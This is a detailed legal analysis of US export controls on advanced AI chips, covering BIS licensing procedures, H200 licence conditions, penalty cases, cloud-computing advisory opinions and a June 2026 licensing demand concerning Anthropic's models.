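The headquarters requirement prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the destination rules by taking delivery through a subsidiary elsewhere. When BIS introduced this requirement on 17 November 2023, in section 744.23(a)(3), it covered .a and .b chips and applied to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

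The AI Diffusion Rule accidentally put the headquarters requirement in doubt. Its worldwide licence requirement for .a chips would cover every Chinese subsidiary anyway, so BIS removed those chips from section 744.23 and relied on section 742.6 instead. Four months later, BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, and exporters began to ask whether the headquarters requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

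In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS stated that exporters still needed a licence to supply these companies anywhere outside the United States. The promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered the headquarters requirement, because that requirement was older than the rule. Crowell & Moring say the guidance resolved an ambiguity created by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule.

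The law was less ambiguous than BIS's enforcement policy. Throughout this period, the text of section 742.6 required a licence for every foreign destination, so an exporter that supplied a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia without one was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce that requirement. It could argue that it had read the promise reasonably, which might reduce a penalty but would not make the shipment lawful. BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators that already had the chips and otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing them.

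The guidance left open whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that exporters have wondered about this since 2023. BIS's use of the plural at one point in the guidance arguably prolongs the debate. The question matters for joint ventures. If a Chinese and a Malaysian group each own half of a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur, the company may have a Chinese ultimate parent, a Malaysian one, both or neither.

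A company is not covered by the headquarters requirement just because it has Chinese customers. The table applies the destination and headquarters rules to the 500 servers that Eastlake, the invented Shanghai company, wants to use, assuming the servers contain 4,000 H100s.

| Who receives the servers | Where | Licence required? |
|---|---|---|
| Eastlake | Shanghai | Yes, because of both the destination and the headquarters |
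| Eastlake's subsidiary | Kuala Lumpur | Yes, because of both the destination and the parent's headquarters |
| Eastlake's subsidiary | Tokyo | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| An independent Malaysian operator | Kuala Lumpur | Yes, because of the destination |
| A US cloud company's subsidiary | Kuala Lumpur | No, if the exporter reports the transaction |
| An independent Japanese operator | Tokyo | No |

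Until November 2026, BIS would not have enforced a licence requirement for the Malaysian operator either, because the older destination rules did not include Malaysia. An operator in the last two rows could still need a licence because of what it plans to do with the chips or because BIS has restricted it specifically. For example, the control on data centres would require a licence if either operator planned to rent all 4,000 chips to Eastlake.

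### Whether an exception applies

For AI chips only a short list of licence exceptions is available, in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii).

The most important licence exception is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS paired it with a requirement to notify the agency about certain chips just below the restricted level. BIS added a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), to the list in section 740.2 in an April 2024 correction, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

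These two exceptions are available for data-centre chips in 3A090.b and for very powerful chips in 3A090.a that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800. The main practical difference between the two categories is that a company may be able to sell a .b chip in China after notifying BIS, but has to apply for a licence to sell an H100 there because it doesn't qualify for either exception.

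The AI Diffusion Rule had added other exceptions. BIS removed several of them in November 2026 but kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which is for companies that move chips between countries while making products.

If no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision. BIS may grant one, even for exports to China. Since January 2026 it has reviewed case by case some applications that it previously presumed it would refuse, including those for Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

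## How does BIS decide licences, attach conditions and punish violations?

A company that needs a licence for AI chips applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. Part 748 of the EAR, *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, allows only a person in the United States to apply for a licence to export from the country, but a foreign company can apply for a licence to reexport. The applicant must name every party to the transaction. If it gives false information or conceals a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. A company that is unsure whether it needs a licence can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but a favourable answer does not oblige BIS to grant a licence later.

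### From filing to decision

Under Part 750, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, BIS has nine days after registering an application to check the classification, ask for missing information, and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application. Defense and State are especially concerned with items that BIS controls for "regional stability", which include AI chips.

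Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite a basis in the statute and the regulations. If a department misses the deadline, BIS assumes it has no objection. When the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS, unless it refers the case | 9 |
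| Referral | Other departments make recommendations | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, after considering the recommendations | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The President | 5 to appeal |

An application must be resolved or sent to the White House within 90 days, and the steps before the President's decision add up to exactly that. The limit excludes some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for American officials to check the recipient abroad. Only a Senate-confirmed official can appeal a decision of the Operating Committee, and only the head of the department can appeal after that, so a department that keeps contesting a shipment has to use its leaders' time.

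If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to the applicant, giving its reasons as far as national security allows and mentioning any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to file an administrative appeal.

BIS also announces in advance how it will review different kinds of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the item, the recipient and the risks without a starting presumption. Neither policy guarantees the result. Companies on the Entity List generally face a presumption of denial, yet the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to supply them, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, according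 to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS granted 16 such licences in the last three quarters of 2025.

### Volumes and delays

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, taking 38 days on average, and approved 85 per cent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attributed the delays partly to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20 per cent of its staff. That figure comes from the Government Accountability Office and covers the whole department, not BIS alone.

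BIS puts the average for 2024 at 60 days, so most of the slowdown seems to have come before the current administration took office. BIS also says that a 43-day government shutdown delayed reviews in late 2025.

However, an average for processed applications leaves out those still pending. Some companies surveyed for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) said their applications had been pending for one to two years. In the same survey, 56 per cent said comparable licences used to take one to three months. Companies that trade with China probably file more contentious applications than most, so their experience may not be typical.

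### The H200 rule

BIS already regulates some remote use through the licences it grants for hardware. The most detailed example is its rule of 15 January 2026 on chip exports to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026), which followed President Trump's announcement in December that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and less advanced chips, if they were already on sale in the United States. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial.

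The change applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Reexports, transfers within China and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. On paper, Eastlake, the hypothetical Shanghai company, therefore has a better chance of getting its 500 servers in Shanghai than at its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for them. BIS also limits shipments to China and Macau by computing power. Their total TPP cannot exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 500,000 to China.

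Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample it chooses from each batch. The tests guard against exporters understating a chip's performance, but they cannot show who will use it.

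BIS addresses that question through what it requires the exporter to find out and certify about the recipient and the recipient's own customers:

- No party on the Entity List and no military or military-intelligence user will get remote access to the chips.
- The recipient has procedures for screening its customers, often called "know your customer" checks, and the exporter has sent BIS a description of them.
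- The exporter has given BIS a list of the intended infrastructure customers that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, it will not pass the weights of models trained on them to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It also will not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

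These conditions go well beyond the ordinary controls. The Entity List by itself restricts the supply of items to a listed company, but for licensed H200s, BIS also forbids the recipient to let that company log in to them. The condition on weights covers trained models, although BIS has since removed model weights from the control list.

The exporter depends on what the recipient tells it, which is the weak point. If a Chinese cloud company buys H200s, Nvidia has to vouch for that company's screening of its own customers. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but remote users are hard to detect.

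Under its new policy towards China, BIS has approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had sought to send. These figures come from licence records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026 using his powers under ECRA, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January rule does not automatically exclude companies on that list, because BIS uses its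 own lists and definitions of military users.

Approved chips have not necessarily been delivered. Records covering December 2025 to May 2026 list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. China was also controlling the trade through case-by-case import licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

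Press reports raise doubts about how carefully BIS examined the buyers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers. Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If these accounts are right, BIS accepted some recipients' assurances without enough scrutiny, and its conditions on remote access depend on the same kind of assurance.

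### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024, BIS had tried another way of supervising remote users. Its validated end-user (VEU) programme already let approved companies in China and India receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS extended the programme to data centres in countries where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

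An operator that wanted this status had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. It also had to explain how much computing power different uses would need and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Its government had to give assurances about the safe use of the technology. Once approved, the operator had to report twice a year on its customers and what they used the chips for. BIS could bar it from supplying computing power above a set threshold to companies or countries of concern. That condition closely resembles the control on data centres that BIS adopted two years later, but it applied only to operators that had asked for the status.

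A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments made the decision. The committee had to be unanimous to approve an operator but could remove one by majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*.

In the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since rescinded, BIS divided the validated end-user (VEU) programme into universal and national validated end users. In August 2025 it also announced that it would end the VEU privileges of foreign-owned chip factories in China. The data-centre guidelines were still in the regulations in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, about three months before the rescission. BIS has continued to approve some recipients in advance. In July 2026 it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without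 individual licences.

### Why conditions are on firmer legal ground

A licence condition about remote customers still regulates the export of a chip. Congress gave BIS power over that export and expressly allowed it to attach conditions. BIS could refuse the shipment altogether, so it can reasonably approve it on terms that reduce the risk it is worried about. This argument would not support a free-standing rule on cloud services, because such a rule would not be tied to a shipment.

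The exporter and the recipient also know the terms before they go ahead. Under Part 750, the licensee is responsible for every licence condition except those directed at another party. The licensee must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. A data-centre operator that accepts servers on the condition that it will not rent them to Eastlake would struggle to argue later that it had no warning of the restriction.

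Licence conditions generally end when the goods become eligible for a licence exception or no longer need a licence. BIS may therefore lose influence over existing data centres when it relaxes its controls on new shipments. Their operators would still have to follow the rest of the EAR, and BIS could still punish earlier violations.

BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. That stops further shipments but does not bring back chips already in a data centre. If the operator breaks its promises, BIS has to rely on penalties and the threat of cutting off future supplies.

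### What the seller knew

Shipping a controlled chip to China without a required licence is a violation even if the seller did not realise it needed one. Knowledge matters more when the need for a licence depends on the customer or the intended use, which the seller may not be able to see. A seller that is aware of a high probability that the customer or use triggers the requirement counts as knowing, and BIS can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more.

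BIS applied this standard to Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip design software. Cadence sold to China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, through a customer account in the name of "Central South CAD Center". BIS reported in *News and Updates* that Cadence's equipment was installed on the university's campus and that the university and the Center shared staff. Cadence admitted exporting with "knowledge or reason to know" that the university would be the end user.

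A chip seller could be in a similar position with a Malaysian operator. If Eastlake's engineers helped design the data hall and the operator refused to name its main tenant, the seller would have trouble claiming it had no idea who would use the servers. The situation would be different if an unexpected tenant signed up a year later, because the seller might have had no warning.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. In the largest chip case so far, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia.

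### Checks abroad

BIS can also send officials to see what happened to an export. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of goods. Only 54 took place before shipment, and the other 1,786 took place after it. BIS officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of them.

A site visit is a good way to confirm that 500 servers are still in the right building, but an inspector would need the operator's customer records or network evidence to learn who has been using them. BIS has more leverage when it checks before deciding on a licence, because it can count a failed or obstructed check against the applicant.

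### How BIS sets penalties

BIS settles many of its large cases. Three recent settlements show how much penalties can vary with the facts, even though the maximum penalty depends largely on the value of the goods.

| Company and date | Value of the goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | $45.3 million | $95 million | About 210% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% |
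| Bosch, June 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip manufacturing equipment, had been supplying a customer that went onto the Entity List in 2020. In 2021 and 2022 it sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to that customer in China, without a licence. BIS fined the company twice the value of the goods, the statutory maximum. The company also agreed to several export compliance audits and to annual certifications. The employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

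The German company Bosch sold sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. The products came from outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule made them subject to the EAR. Bosch reported the violations itself and cooperated with the investigation, and BIS set the penalty at half the value of the goods, a quarter of the rate that Applied Materials paid. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of the penalty as credit for profits that Bosch agreed to surrender to the Justice Department. BIS said the case showed the benefits of self-disclosure, but also that Bosch had missed several opportunities to avoid the violations.

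Cadence paid a penalty of more than twice the value of its exports to the university's alias. The total can exceed twice the value because each small transaction has its own fixed maximum. Cadence also forfeited $45 million under a separate agreement with the Justice Department. The company admitted 56 violations over five years. It committed two more when it transferred software and technology already in China to Phytium, another company linked to the university. The case therefore covered a change of user after delivery, but Cadence had handed over the items themselves, whereas a cloud customer can only use them remotely.

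BIS's administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but almost nine-tenths of the 2025 total came from one case, against Cadence. BIS also uses milder measures. In fiscal 2025 it sent 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232.

### Denial orders and the Entity List

BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in exports subject to the EAR. For many exporters, losing access to American goods would hurt more than a fine. In fiscal 2025, BIS issued 29 of these orders against parties with criminal convictions. Such an order can last up to ten years from the conviction.

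BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without proving that it broke a rule, if the company's activities are contrary to American national security or foreign policy. That makes the list useful against companies that BIS would struggle to fine because they have no assets in the United States. A Malaysian operator that secretly served a Chinese military laboratory could lose its supply of new chips and spare parts this way, although a listing would not switch off the servers it already had.

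The strength of the threat also depends on how often BIS adds parties to the list. BIS made 465 additions in 2023 and added 142 parties in 2025, but Warren wrote in July 2026 that it had added none since 9 October 2025.

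## Why did BIS say that renting computing power was not an export?

BIS set out its position in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions about how the EAR apply to its situation. It wrote them in 2009, 2011 and 2014, before it had any controls on AI chips. Lawyers draw three claims from them:

- A cloud provider exports nothing by supplying computing capacity.
- A customer that puts controlled data or software on the cloud is responsible for any export that results.
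- Software that someone uses remotely without downloading it has not been exported.

### The provider ships nothing

In October 2008 a company that BIS has not named asked the agency about cloud computing and "grid" computing, in which customers run programs over the internet on a loose group of computers, often in different places. The company described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on data they supplied. Customers needed no special expertise, though they had to download some software, which was generally open source. The provider could not see which application a customer was running.

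BIS (2009) replied the following January that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR regulate items, and a customer who logs in to someone else's computer does not receive one.

BIS's answer covers only the computing itself. If a provider also sends software subject to the EAR to its customer, it is exporting that software. Providing manuals, instructions or consulting on how to use the system is also an export, unless the information is publicly available. If a data-centre operator in Virginia sent Eastlake, the invented Shanghai company, a confidential guide to running jobs on its servers, the operator would be exporting technology, though it might not need a licence.

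The company had also asked about APP, a licence exception for computers. Exporters could use it only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to the machines, whether in person or "computationally". The company argued that a cloud provider could not apply this condition, because cloud software sends work to whichever machines are free and nobody can tell which user has reached which computer. BIS accepted the argument for systems that work this way. The condition still applied to other systems, even if the computer was used for "a service that is not subject to the EAR".

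In the same letter, BIS treated the rental as outside its rules and accepted that the terms of a computer's export could restrict who used it remotely. The second point matters more for AI chips than it did for cloud services in 2009, because a customer training a large model usually reserves a block of machines for days or weeks. The operator is therefore likely to know which chips the customer is using, and the practical difficulty that persuaded BIS to relax the condition would be much smaller.

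The company did not ask whether a new customer changes the "end user" of a server already in place, and BIS did not discuss it. That omission mattered later, when BIS began to treat work for a new customer as a possible in-country transfer.

### The customer answers for its own data

The company also asked whether it would be the exporter of data that a customer's work produced. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States who, as a party receiving the "primary benefit" of the transaction, has the authority to decide on and control sending an item abroad. BIS reasoned that a customer who exports stored data or results gets that benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as an agent for a foreign party. By this reasoning, if Eastlake trained a model in Virginia and downloaded the weights, the operator would not be the exporter.

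It is less clear who the exporter would be. BIS said that the foreign customer received the primary benefit but could not be the exporter, because it was outside the United States. BIS therefore identified no exporter in the letter for a foreign customer's download. The usual summary, that the customer is the exporter, works better for American customers. In *The export control implications of cloud computing*, López-Casero (2011) describes a US company that stores controlled technical data on an American provider's servers, where somebody in India downloads it. She expects the government to hold the US company responsible, although it did not send the file to India itself.

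In January 2011 BIS extended this reasoning to the provider's staff. A cloud company had asked whether it needed deemed export licences for foreign network administrators in the United States who might see customers' controlled technology. BIS said it did not need them, because the provider was not an "exporter" and so "would not be making a 'deemed export'" when an administrator monitored the data (quoted in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach*, 2011).

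The blog objects that a deemed exporter is, by definition, someone who has not exported anything in the ordinary sense, so showing that the provider is not an ordinary exporter doesn't settle whether it has made a deemed export. This seems right, at least as a criticism of the quoted sentence. A better argument for BIS's answer might have been that the customer releases the technology, since it chose to upload the files. López-Casero points out that the opinion seems to leave the customer as the only party that could be liable, so the customer would have to make sure that the provider's foreign staff could not read its files.

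Customers had little chance of meeting that responsibility. Schoorl (2012), in *Clicking the "Export" Button*, explains that cloud software moved customers' data between data centres to balance the load and kept copies in several places. A BIS official had reportedly confirmed that saving controlled data on a foreign server was an export, but customers who did not know where their data would go could not name a destination in a licence application. Many lawyers advised their clients to keep controlled technology off the cloud.

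BIS dealt with much of this problem in a June 2016 rule. According to Latham & Watkins, sending or storing unclassified technology or source code no longer counts as an export if the owner protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets a specified standard and does not intentionally store it in a Group D:5 country. An export occurs only when the owner gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means of access, such as a password or decryption key. The rule is more useful for storage than for computing, because a server usually has to decrypt data before working on it.

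These duties do little to limit rentals of AI chips. Eastlake could train a language model with its own data and publicly available software, neither of which would normally need a licence.

### Using software without downloading it

The third letter concerned "cloud-based storefronts", where customers pay to use an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. A company asked in September 2014 whether the 2009 opinion covered this business. It also asked whether it needed a licence to let certain foreign governments use encryption software that it could not freely export to them.

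In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS said that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the result. Because the software stays where it is, BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence for the government users. It did warn that there "may be export of technology in this context", so a provider still has to consider what information the application reveals.

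BIS then considered a server abroad. A company could use a licence exception to send the encryption software to a non-government customer in most countries, so that the customer could set up a storefront there. If government users then ran the software on that server, there would be no reexport. BIS thus accepted that a foreign host could lawfully receive a product and let others use it remotely, even if they would have needed a licence to receive it themselves. Chinese companies later rented AI chips in third countries in much the same way. However, BIS was writing about encryption software, and it did not address whether the new users might cause an in-country transfer.

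Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this a "literalist" view of software exports. Its example is a foreign user who runs Adobe Photoshop on a remote server. Apart from a slight delay on a poor connection, the program works as it would on the user's own computer, so it seems odd for the law to treat the two cases differently.

There is a practical reason to treat remote use differently from an export. Someone who downloads a program can copy it, study it, pass it on and keep using it after the seller ends the relationship. A remote user generally can't, and the same is true of someone renting a chip. This argument works well if a control is meant to keep the product itself out of the wrong hands, but less well if it is meant to deny someone the results of using the product, which is the main concern with AI training.

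### How much weight the opinions carry

The 2009 and 2014 opinions are letters signed by the director of a BIS division, and they did not amend the EAR. BIS ended the 2009 letter by warning that "any deviation" from the facts it had been given might lead to different obligations. Morgan Lewis (2012) likewise told clients that an opinion applies only to the facts it discusses.

Some of those facts fit a modern AI rental poorly. For example, an IaaS customer usually chooses its own programs, and an operator that has reserved 500 servers for one client knows much more about the job than the provider in the 2009 letter did. These differences matter more for the access condition on exported computers than for the central claim that the provider ships nothing, which is true of a rental of any size.

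Other companies relied on the letters anyway, partly because they had little other guidance. BIS was the only main export control agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). Latham & Watkins credit the 2014 letter with allowing online software businesses to grow without treating every customer's visit as a possible export. In May 2026, BIS still listed all three letters on its website in *Advisory Opinions*, a list of opinions it considers of general interest.

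A company whose business matched the facts in a letter could reasonably argue that BIS should not punish it for following the agency's advice. A company whose business differed would have a weaker argument, which might help more to reduce a penalty than to avoid one. Neither company could expect BIS to keep the same interpretation forever.

The opinions are also limited as evidence of what the law allows. BIS was interpreting its own regulations and did not say that Congress had denied it power over cloud services. It wrote all three opinions before Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

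### Weapons work was never exempt

Even in 2009, BIS did not give cloud providers complete freedom over whom they served. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what Americans do as well as what they ship, under a power that Congress has since put into ECRA. BIS told the company that this section applied to cloud services although the services themselves were not subject to the EAR. As the section then stood, a provider needed a licence if three things were true:

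- The provider was a US person performing a contract, service or employment.
- It knew that the work would "directly assist" a weapons project.
- The project involved the design, development, production or use of missiles in or by a country in Group D:4, or of chemical or biological weapons anywhere. For chemical and biological weapons, stockpiling also counted.

BIS added that providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. The missile rule depended on where the work took place or which country it was for, so a provider that knew a customer was involved in missile work should consider the customer's location. Since the provider in the 2009 letter could not see what its customers were running, it would seldom have known enough to need a licence. But it could not safely ignore warning signs from other sources, such as a contract naming a missile laboratory as the client.

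By 2025 the EAR also restricted help for certain countries' military-intelligence services through two separate rules. Under section 744.6, a US person may need a licence to provide "support", including a service, even if nobody exports an item. Section 744.22 applies to foreigners as well as Americans, but only if they export, reexport or transfer in-country an item subject to the EAR and know that a military-intelligence user or purpose is involved. A Malaysian operator with no American staff is therefore outside the first rule, but it can fall under the second if it transfers chips that are subject to the EAR.

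Sanctions law can still bar an American provider from renting computing power to a sanctioned person, even though BIS does not regulate the rental. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can prohibit services as well as goods, and BIS reminded the company in 2009 that it might need OFAC's permission for certain destinations or people. But the United States has no general embargo on services to China, so OFAC's rules usually allow an ordinary Chinese technology company to rent servers.

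### A proposal to identify foreign customers

By 2023 BIS was worried that China would get around the new export controls by renting chips. In the October 2023 rule that introduced the current chip thresholds, it asked the public what further regulation of infrastructure as a service would be appropriate and how a provider could tell that a customer was developing a powerful AI model. The request imposed no duties.

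In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. They would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The proposal would let the department restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign persons or places.

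For this proposal, the department relied on IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, instead of ECRA. President Trump had issued an executive order in January 2021 on foreign hackers' misuse of American cloud services, under a national emergency over cyberattacks. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added reporting of large training runs. IEEPA lets the president regulate many kinds of dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, so the department did not have to find that an item was being exported.

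That basis was easier to remove than a statute, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the main basis for the reporting duty, though the identity checks also rested on the 2021 order. Providers have no duty to identify customers under the proposed rule unless the department makes it final. The proposal would not have covered the independent Malaysian operator in Eastlake's case anyway, unless the operator was reselling an American company's cloud services.

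### The warning of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS used its export control powers to issue the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as "an update to previous advisory opinions". The agency said it had determined that access to advanced chips for AI training could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in Macau and the Group D:5 countries. It described three situations in which someone might need a licence.

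| What happens | Who may need the licence |
|---|---|
| A supplier exports, reexports or transfers chips to an IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country | The supplier |
| The end use or end user changes for chips that a provider already has, and someone knows that the chips will train models for such a company | The party making the transfer, probably the provider |
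| A US person gives support or performs a service, knowing that it will or may assist such training | The US person |

All three situations also require knowledge that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or user, or a purpose connected with weapons of mass destruction. This condition is easy to miss because BIS put it in the sentence that introduces the list and left it out of the three descriptions. At the end of the statement, BIS again said that training for companies headquartered in D:5 countries may require a licence, without repeating the condition. A cautious provider might conclude that it needed a licence for any Chinese customer. Crowell & Moring and Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) both treat the condition as part of the test, which fits the text better.

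The third situation was the least new, because BIS had applied section 744.6 to cloud services since 2009. But the statement describes a looser link between the service and its result. In 2009 the provider had to know that its service would "directly assist" a weapons project, while in 2025 it only had to know that the service "may assist" the training of a model and what the model was for.

The second situation went further beyond the opinions, because BIS was now treating AI training for a new client as a possible in-country transfer of chips that had not moved or changed owner. It later used a similar idea in the November 2026 rule. But the EAR defined an end user, as Schoorl quoted it in 2012, as a person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the exported items, and a cloud customer uses the chips but does not obviously receive them. BIS may have a better argument that the end *use*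 has changed, for example when an operator that has been serving banks begins training a model for a military laboratory.

BIS's wording also fits operators that train models for their clients better than operators that only provide the machines. It refers to chips that the "transferee" will use to train models "for or on behalf of" a D:5-headquartered company, but in an ordinary IaaS contract, the client trains the model itself. BIS presumably meant to cover both, since it named IaaS providers, but a defendant could exploit the difference.

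The statement did not change the text of the EAR. It did not restrict ordinary commercial training, even for Chinese companies, or limit how much computing power a provider could rent to them. It covered only training, which BIS defined as feeding data into a model and using optimisation algorithms to improve its performance. It did not cover running a finished model, although the older weapons and military-intelligence rules could still apply to that.

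In practice, it probably mainly changed what BIS expected companies to find out. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the documents BIS issued that day set new expectations for due diligence, though they were not regulations. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", or avoid learning facts that would trigger a licence requirement. In separate guidance, it listed warning signs such as sudden increases in orders and deliveries to residential addresses. It also advised closer scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips, according to Reed Smith. In 2009, a provider could simply answer that it could not see its customers' work, but after May 2025 it took a greater risk if it had chosen not to look.

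Even so, knowledge of the model's purpose is hard to prove. If Eastlake told its operator that it was training a shopping assistant, and nothing suggested otherwise, the operator would not need a licence under the policy, even if a Chinese intelligence service adopted the finished model a year later. That would change if the operator had seen a contract between Eastlake and that service before training began.

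BIS also said it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for parties headquartered in D:5 countries, even if the companies had not broken the EAR. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes the statement as a warning especially relevant to foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use. The business continued after the warning, and a year later Tan still described the large rentals by INF Tech and Tencent as legal.

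## Is giving a foreigner access to an AI model an export?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on AI models instead of chips. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected organisations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in an is-informed letter that it needed a licence to export either model or release it to any foreign person.

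Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June.

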